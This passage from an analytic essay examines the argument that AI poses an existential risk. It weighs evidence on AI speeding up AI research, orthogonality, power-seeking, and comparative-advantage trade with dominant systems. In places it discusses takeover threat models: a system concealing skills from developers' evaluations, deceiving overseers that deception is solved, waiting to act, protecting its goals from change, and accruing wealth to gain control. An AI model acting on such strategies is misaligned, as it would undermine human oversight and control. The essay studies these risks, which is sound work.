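A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the public evidence alone is only moderately strong. METR saw more evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what the team found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The index is also a scalar, so calling progress "nearly twice as fast" assumes that a point near the top represents as much progress as a point lower down. Dominance was meant to avoid that sort of assumption.

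A doubled pace would imply that AI is adding a great deal of research labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability depends on better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by a factor of four to nine (2² to 3²). Cotra raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

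Cotra offers this as a reason for alarm, and a tenfold gain in labour in so short a time is remarkable. But in the same calculation, ten times the labour yields only twice the progress, which is a strong form of Thorstad's diminishing returns. Whether doubling progress is enough for an intelligence explosion depends on how much further the labour grows as the models improve.

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the assessment is strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. More capable models have supplied much more labour than he expected, and a doubled pace rules out the strictest views of how much experiments limit progress. Computing power could still become a bottleneck later, which he always found more plausible. Some improvements may also appear only in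 larger training runs, which extra labour can't replace. Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this finding.

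AI research is also a jagged capability in its own right. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results by the time a person would need:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
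| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates at least roughly doubled in seven months, and they rose proportionally more on longer tasks. They vary just as much between kinds of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. If the results were independent, an agent given one task of each kind would complete both about 20% of the time.

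According to Efosa Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI maintains that "humans are still central to AI development". This seriously qualifies Chalmers's first premise. His proof requires each system to build the next, but at present people and AI systems do it together. The people supply whatever the systems lack, and those gaps can limit how much the systems speed up the work. A commenter on a post by Thomas Kwa gives the example of a team where half the work isn't coding, and the coding is useless without that half. Instant coding would only double the team's output.

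### Whether the other capabilities follow

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain this by a general factor in human intelligence. Chalmers warns that such correlations need not hold in artificial systems. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* gives a reason. An employer can assume that any adult applicant has certain basic abilities because people share an evolutionary history and a way of growing up. AI systems don't share that background.

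Some evaluations suggest that AI capabilities rise together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The acceleration was caused by the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so one change in training seems to have raised several measures at once. GPT-5 also scored higher than GPT-4 in seven of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains, but not in the other three.

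In the workplace study, the performance of six AI systems varied more across cognitive dimensions than across model families. Knowing which ability a test demands therefore tells you more about how a system will do than knowing which company built it. One likely explanation is that the companies use similar methods and data. If so, an AI system that used those methods to do AI research would probably reproduce the same gaps in its successors, and a defender couldn't expect a rival's system to fill them. But the study covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether the gaps are closing.

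Even a strong correlation between research skill and skill at the other tasks would be hard to extrapolate to future systems. Larger training budgets make models better at both AI research and persuasion, so the two scores would rise together across past systems even if research skill did nothing for persuasion. Chalmers's premise requires only that the pattern continue, whatever its cause. But a pattern that comes from training budgets might break once systems improve mainly through better algorithms that target particular skills.

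The training method gives a better idea of where this link might fail. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use where success is ill-defined or takes years to confirm. Hacking should therefore follow AI research closely, since a program can check at once whether a break-in worked. Persuasion by text should follow fairly closely, because a questionnaire can measure a change of mind in minutes. Long-range strategy should lag furthest behind, because an AI researcher can't easily train a strategist while nobody has a good way to score strategy. H′ may therefore be low for the task that a defender most needs to include.

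In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so weak judgement could slow G as well as H. These are only two tasks, though, and the tests did not include Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models, which were not public.

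Forecasters disagree about how much this weakness matters. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the authors thought AI that could replace the best human AI researchers was more likely than not to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same day, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They also expected the pace of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than its capabilities would.

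The first forecast is mostly a claim about G, and the step from G to virtually all tasks is Chalmers's second premise with a predicted date. The forecast's main evidence is an estimated speed-up at one company, whereas METR's public measurements cover well-specified tasks. That is good evidence for the claim about G but little evidence for the step to virtually all tasks. The chasm is a description of the present, and a system that became much better at AI research might find ways to train judgement that people have missed. Repeating METR's test would help show which view is right. If models keep getting faster at research while their evaluations remain useless, G is growing without at least one of the skills that, according to the second premise, should rise with it.

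## Whether the argument works once dominance replaces intelligence

Even if AI systems come to outperform people at every strategically relevant task, through an intelligence explosion or slower progress, a defender of the risk argument still has to explain why people would then lose control. Without the word "intelligence", the argument requires one list of tasks and one group of people to compare the system with. Let S be the six tasks tested earlier: strategy, persuasion, AI research, technology research, hacking and physical operations. Let H be the people who would oppose the system, acting together and using the tools they would have at the time, except the system itself.

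1. People will build an AI system that outperforms H at every task in S.
2. Any profile of scores on S can go together with a wide range of final goals, including many that conflict with human interests.
3. A system that outperforms H at every task in S and has such goals would probably take control from humanity for good.
4. Therefore AI poses an existential risk.

Carlsmith also includes a separate premise that permanently losing control would be a catastrophe. Someone who expected the machines to create a wonderful future could deny this premise.

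### Possible goals and probable goals

The conclusion doesn't follow yet, because premise 2 covers only what can happen, not how likely it is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* attributes part of the confusion to the name "orthogonality". The usual arguments for the thesis establish only that almost any pairing of intelligence and motivation is logically and physically possible. But many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which suggests a much stronger claim about how likely bad goals are. Carlsmith makes a similar point, which he first heard from Chalmers, that intelligence and good goals could still go together in practice even if every pairing were possible in principle.

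Even a proof that the two were uncorrelated wouldn't be enough. If 1% of systems at every level of capability had harmful goals, capability and goals would be uncorrelated and harmful goals would still be rare. The defender therefore has to replace premise 2 with a claim about likelihood:

> 2*. A system that outperforms H at every task in S has a substantial chance of having final goals that conflict with human interests.

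The orthogonality thesis supports 2* only by removing the objection that a system so capable couldn't have such goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the thesis this modest role. Training a system to be very good at finding means to ends doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike power. The positive evidence for 2* has to come from how developers train AI systems and how often the training goes wrong.

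With 2*, the argument works as a calculation. If the first premise has a 40% chance of being true, a system of that kind has a 30% chance of having harmful goals, and such a system with harmful goals has a 70% chance of taking control, the risk is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 8.4%. These percentages are invented, but the conclusion follows whenever all three are substantial. Häggström also treats the conclusion as a probability, and in 2021 he put the risk over the next hundred years at around 10%.

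### How the old equivocation can return

The calculation is correct only if S and H stay the same throughout. Suppose a defender supports premise 1 with AI's rapid progress in research and hacking, and supports premise 3 by describing what a system could do if it also ran factories and planned decades ahead. Each premise may be true for its own list of capabilities, but the system in premise 1 might not be able to do what premise 3 describes. The comparison group can also shift, from the best individuals in premise 1 to all of humanity in premise 3.

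A shift between premises 1 and 2* is harder to notice. Suppose a hundred possible systems outperform H at the six tasks, and thirty of them have harmful goals. If forty of the hundred also outperform H at moral reasoning, all forty could be among the seventy with harmless goals. A 30% chance of harmful goals among systems that outperform H at the six tasks is therefore compatible with no chance among those that also outperform H at moral reasoning. A defender who estimates the danger from the six tasks alone, and then predicts that people will build a system that is better than humans at everything, repeats the equivocation that Müller and Cannon describe, even without using the word "intelligence".

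### Whether moral reasoning belongs on the list

The defender must then choose whether S includes moral reasoning. If it does, Müller and Cannon can say that a system better than people at moral reasoning would see that its harmful goal was wrong and give it up. Defenders of the risk argument suppose that the improved AlphaGo in their example can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but cannot think that bribery is less honourable than good play or that world domination would cause suffering. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it could have the first thought but not the others.

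If S leaves out moral reasoning, one can ask whether the system could still outmanoeuvre people. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Müller, posting as VCM, wrote that purely instrumental intelligence would be very limited. He argued that a system needs a fairly high degree of generality to be an existential risk, and that this much generality would rule out orthogonality.

He is right that the six tasks require some understanding of morality. A system planning to seize power would have to predict which officers would refuse an unlawful order and which volunteers would join a cause. But it would not need to share people's moral judgements to predict them, just as a caterer who follows no religion can learn which dishes observant guests will refuse.

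"Moral reasoning" therefore covers two tasks. The first is predicting what people will judge to be right, which a tester can score by asking them. The second is working out what is right, which nobody can score without first settling the disputed moral questions. Only the first clearly helps a system gain power, and the defender can include it in S without conceding that the system would improve its goals.

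Evidence from language models bears mainly on the first task. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites work showing that these models have a high degree of moral understanding, and describes one that refused a request and gave the correct moral reasons. This is a good reply to older stories in which a superintelligent machine takes an instruction too literally. The refusal is also some evidence that training can make a model act on moral reasons, though the paper accepts that goals may generalise somewhat badly in new situations. But the refusal may not have come from the model's moral understanding, because developers also train models to refuse.

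Dung argues in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that opponents of orthogonality, such as Müller and Cannon, have to hold that moral reasoning and knowledge constrain which final goals a system has. It isn't enough that the system can reason about ethics at a superhuman level.

### Considering a moral claim without accepting it

Häggström's defence addresses this gap by distinguishing two senses in which a thought can be "accessible" to a system. In the first, the system can consider whether a claim is true. In the second, it can also conclude that the claim is true. A superintelligent system can consider anything that people can. But greater intelligence doesn't make every conclusion easier to reach, because it also helps a system reject falsehoods. For example, a very intelligent system is less likely than a foolish one to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

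Häggström then applies this to the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, and the number of wins stays the same, the claim is false, and a superintelligent Go player would reject it. If it means more violations of the Ten Commandments, the system can accept the claim as true without acting on it, because its only goal is to win at Go.

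Häggström also explains why reflection might leave a goal unchanged. A system deciding whether to replace its goal needs a standard to judge by, and the one it has is its current goal. A system that wants paperclips would therefore choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which is usually the goal it already has. In one exception he describes, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser complies, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximiser agrees to change its goal because that leads to more paperclips.

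People often seem to change their goals, and Häggström suggests that they do so partly because they don't know clearly what they want. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a superintelligence couldn't rise above paperclips, Häggström replied that a system that gave up paperclips would never have had them as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until a worthier goal turns up". He later admitted that this reply was partly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he was defending.

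The reply is also most convincing for a system that checks every decision against a single written objective. A system that learned many conflicting tendencies in training might have no fixed standard by which to protect its goals. Müller made a related demand on the forum, asking people who rely on instrumental intelligence to explain what it would mean in the machines developers are building, not just in rational choice theory.

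Another of Müller's replies helps Häggström's case. Müller wrote that he and Cannon had no theory of goals, and that an agent might need some immovable goal to judge anything. If so, that goal is what Bostrom calls a final goal, and reflection couldn't remove it. Müller also said that he and Cannon assume reflection on goals doesn't have random results. But they need reflection to lead to a safe goal, and it could reliably lead a system to the same goal without that goal being good for people.

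### If there are objective moral truths

Häggström's main reservation is that moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, might be correct. Realism alone wouldn't make a superintelligent system safe. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover the moral truth, and knowing it would have to compel the agent to act on it. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical of it, but doesn't rule it out.

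If realism had a 60% chance of being true, and each of the other two conditions had a 60% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold would be only about 22%. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* is more optimistic. It argues that a very intelligent system would realise that some things are worth pursuing, and would pursue them if it were really rational. After considering replies to this argument, it gives the orthogonality thesis about a 50% chance. The step about rationality is the weakest, because it assumes that a rational agent must be moved by moral truths, which is Häggström's third condition.

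On either estimate, the chance of harmful goals goes down but doesn't disappear. If the system had a 50% chance of becoming moral, and a 30% chance of harmful goals if it didn't, there would still be a 15% chance of harmful goals to support premise 2*. Häggström also describes intermediate possibilities. A system that kept revising its goals might end up at one of a few stable ones, and which one could depend on where it started. Developers would then have to choose the starting point well.

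Becoming moral wouldn't necessarily make the system safe for people either. If the true morality required maximizing pleasure, a system that acted on it might convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Bostrom discusses this possibility and proposes a compromise that would leave the Milky Way to us. Müller and Cannon also think the view that human extinction would be ethically best has some merit.

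Recent experiments raise a more ordinary version of this problem. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) describes language models trained on three sets of principles: those of a virtuous agent, those of an agent subordinate to human authorities, and generic principles of being helpful and harmless. The researchers tested whether the models would endorse or adopt behaviours that would raise existential risk in a super-powerful system. Training for subordination reduced those behaviours, but it also made it easier for users to get the models to do ordinary harmful things. The tests used current models, so they are weak evidence about a system that dominates H, but they suggest that good character and willingness to accept human control are different properties. Premise 3 depends on willingness to accept human control.

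*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis on other grounds. It traces both the values that select goals and the reasoning that achieves them to evolution, and calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because it assumes the two are absolutely separate. This may be a good account of animals, but evolution favours values that help an organism survive and reproduce. An AI system that valued its own survival above all would be no safer than one that valued paperclips.

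### Power must not fall when a capability rises

To get from scores to power in premise 3, the defender has to assume that a system's power never falls when one of its capabilities rises and everything else stays the same. Otherwise, the system with the higher scores could be less powerful.

Müller and Cannon in effect argue that the assumption fails for moral reasoning. Häggström reads them as saying that abilities beyond instrumental intelligence make an agent worse at achieving its original goals. On that view, a system that became better at ethics would become less likely to take over.

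The assumption can also fail because other people react. If everyone knows a negotiator is very good at deceiving people, nobody believes the negotiator's promises. A company might let a system with a moderate hacking score stay connected to its computers but disconnect one with a top score.

A defender can answer that the system could hide the skill or not use it, since an unused skill does the system no harm if nobody knows about it. But this answer fails if developers measure the skill before release, unless the system can deceive them. Carlsmith warns that deceptive systems would have an incentive to make people think the problem of deception was solved. The assumption is therefore plausible for skills that a system can conceal, and doubtful for those that its opponents can measure and respond to.

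Even if the assumption always holds, it implies only that the system would do at least as well as people with H's abilities would do *in the system's position*, which is a weaker claim than premise 3. Those people might do very badly. For example, a group of brilliant generals locked in a basement with no money or troops would be unlikely to take over the country.

A simple formula shows how much position matters. Suppose each side's strength is its skill multiplied by its resources, and its chance of winning is its share of the total strength. If humans have a skill of 10 and 100 units of resources, their strength is 1,000.

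| System's skill | System's resources | Chance of taking control |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1% |
| 20 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 50 | 50% |
| 10.1 | 100 | 50.2% |
| 20 | 100 | 67% |

Doubling the system's skill raises its chance only from 1% to 2%. With twice the humans' skill, it still needs half their resources for an even chance. The fourth row shows a different problem, which is that a system 1% more skilled than its opponents dominates them but, with equal resources, is hardly more likely to win than to lose. The defender has to restore the margin in Bostrom's definition for "probably" in premise 3 to be true.

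The formula leaves out growth over time, which could help the system. If the system's resources doubled every few months while its opponents' stayed the same, they would grow from 1 unit to 50 in fewer than six doublings. A defender of premise 3 therefore has to explain how quickly skill brings resources and why people wouldn't stop this growth.

### Grace's doubts that ability decides

Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts critique, argues that ability may not decide such contests, because money, allies, social standing and evident trustworthiness also bring power. The argument assumes that a lead in intelligence eventually outweighs all of these, and Grace knows of no reason to believe that.

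As everyday evidence, she cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. She also notes that Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world, and that elected politicians are only somewhat more intelligent than average.

This is good evidence against the claim that intelligence by itself brings power, but it is weaker evidence against premise 3, because members of Mensa don't outperform the rest of humanity combined at strategy, persuasion and hacking. Replacing "intelligence" with dominance helps the argument's defender on this point, since the skills in S are more closely related to power than an IQ score is.

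Replacing intelligence with dominance also helps answer Grace's comparison with corporations. Companies have different goals from most people and can do far more than any individual. Grace says that, by the risk argument's reasoning, they should already have taken over the world. Under the rebuilt argument, no company satisfies premise 1, because none outperforms everyone who might oppose it at all six tasks. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) likewise answer that groups of people can't scale up their abilities as far as AI systems can.

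Grace's doubts about position are harder to answer. The income from an AI system's work may go to its owners, so a system could manage factories better than anyone else in the world and still not have one. The amount of AI labour matters as well. Grace argues that the dangerous systems probably couldn't take over if all of them together could do only slightly more thinking than von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilisations.

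There may also be less room for improvement than the argument assumes. No player, however intelligent, can beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses. In competitive tasks, when both sides improve, their gains may cancel out. Grace imagines superb AI prosecutors facing equally good AI defence lawyers, with the courts reaching much the same results as before.

Jenner and Treutlein mainly reply that people will keep building more capable systems until some can overpower humanity, even if a system only somewhat better than people could not. This avoids many of Grace's objections to a slightly superhuman system, but it makes premise 1 harder to defend. H includes the tools and defences that people will have by then, so the system has to overtake an H that is also growing.

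### Whether the system would try

A system can have the highest score on every task without trying to take control. Carlsmith therefore also requires agentic planning (pursuing objectives through plans) and strategic awareness (understanding what power would make possible). A program that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't meet the first condition if it has no objective of its own that the plan serves. AlphaGo plans, but it doesn't meet the second condition because its model of the world covers only the Go board.

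The usual reason for expecting a planning system to seek power is the instrumental convergence thesis. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes this as the claim that AI systems are likely to pursue resources, self-preservation and self-improvement because these are useful for very many final goals. The thesis is plausible, but *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* concludes that nobody has yet given a satisfactory general formulation of it, or a formal proof.

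Grace adds that taking over the world would usually be a ridiculous way to get what one wants. World domination might help her find good romance, for example, but it would take far too much effort. As an invented example, suppose a system can achieve 80% of its goal by working within the law, all of it by taking control, and none of it if it tries to take control and fails. To achieve as much of the goal as possible on average, it should try only if its chance of success is above 80%. If lawful work would achieve only 10% of the goal, it should try at any chance above 10%.

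The two parts of premise 3 are connected because greater ability raises the system's chance of success, which gives it more reason to try. A system with a 2% chance of success today might also behave well and wait, as Carlsmith suggests some would do long after release. People could lower the risk by making lawful work more rewarding for such a system, but they would have to know what it wanted.

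### Trading with a system that is better at everything

Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, thinks AI systems whose goals differ from ours are more likely to work within the law than to seize power. He expects that no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. The systems would instead campaign for legal rights, get jobs and exchange their labour for property. He argues that people could well benefit, because specialisation and trade can make both sides better off.

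The economic principle behind such gains is comparative advantage. It applies even when one side dominates the other. Suppose an AI system and a person can each spend a day writing reports or repairing machines:

| | Reports in a day | Repairs in a day | Reports lost per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is better at both tasks, but it could write four reports in the time it takes to do a repair, while the person could write only half a report in the time they take to do one. Suppose the AI needs two repairs a day. If it does them itself, they take 40% of the day, leaving time for 12 reports. If it hires the person to do them, it can write 20. Any wage between 1 and 8 reports for the two repairs leaves both better off. At a wage of 3, the AI keeps 17 reports instead of 12, and the person gets 3 instead of 1.

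So people could still be worth employing under complete dominance, as the specialists were in the model of firms by Imas and colleagues. But the example assumes a fixed number of AI systems. Suppose the AI can run a second copy of itself for a day by giving up 1 report. The copy can do five repairs, so the AI gives up only 0.4 of a report for two repairs. The person can earn more than that by working alone, so the AI no longer has any reason to hire them.

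The example also assumes that neither side can take what the other has. If the AI seized the person's land and electricity and used them to run the copy, it would have 32 reports a day as well as its two repairs, compared with 17 reports from trade. Comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to trade rather than do everything itself, but not a reason to trade rather than steal. That reason has to come from laws and people able to enforce them, and premise 3 is about whether people could still enforce them.

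Employment wouldn't keep people in control even if everyone obeyed the law. A hospital cleaner may be worth employing but have no say in how the hospital is run. Control could also pass to AI systems through ordinary saving. If they owned 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grew by 20% a year while everyone else's grew by 3%, they would own half of the total after about 30 years. The legal rights Barnett discusses would make this possible, but it would happen more slowly if the systems' owners kept the income, as Grace expects. Carlsmith notes that a system seeking power could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services.

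Human engineers who supplied the AI's electricity could bargain for more than wages, but only until it could replace them.

### The weaker argument, and where the difficulty moves

Carlsmith's version of the argument requires only that a system outperform people at some set of tasks that bring significant power. This makes it much easier to defend the claim that people will build such a system, but harder to defend the claim that the system would take control, because opponents could exploit its weak spots. The table below compares the two versions using the same H. The percentages are again invented.

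| | Better at every task in S | Better at some set that gives power |
|---|---|---|
| People build such a system | 40% | 90% |
| It has harmful goals | 30% | 30% |
| It takes control if it does | 70% | 40% |
| Overall risk | 8.4% | 10.8% |

In the first column, premise 1 is the hardest to defend. The defender has to show that AI will overtake a well-equipped humanity at six tasks, including long-range strategy, which nobody can yet measure. In the second column, the last premise is the hardest to defend. Carlsmith's estimates follow the same pattern. In 2021 he gave a 65% chance that the kind of systems he describes would be feasible by 2070, but only about a 5% chance of catastrophe. This implies about an 8% chance that all his other premises hold if such systems are feasible. In 2022 he raised his estimate of the chance of catastrophe to more than 10%.

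The overall risk in the second column is at least as high as in the first, because any system that meets the stronger condition also meets the weaker one. It is therefore a mistake to find the strong argument more worrying than the weak one.

The table also shows how much the objection from jagged profiles would lower the estimated risk. The second column gives a 40% chance that people build a fully dominant system and a further 50% chance that they build only jagged ones. For the figures to agree, a jagged system with harmful goals must have a 16% chance of taking control. If a critic proved that every AI system would always have some weak spot, the risk in the first column would fall to zero. The risk in the second column would fall from 10.8% to about 4.3%, assuming people built jagged systems instead of the dominant ones.
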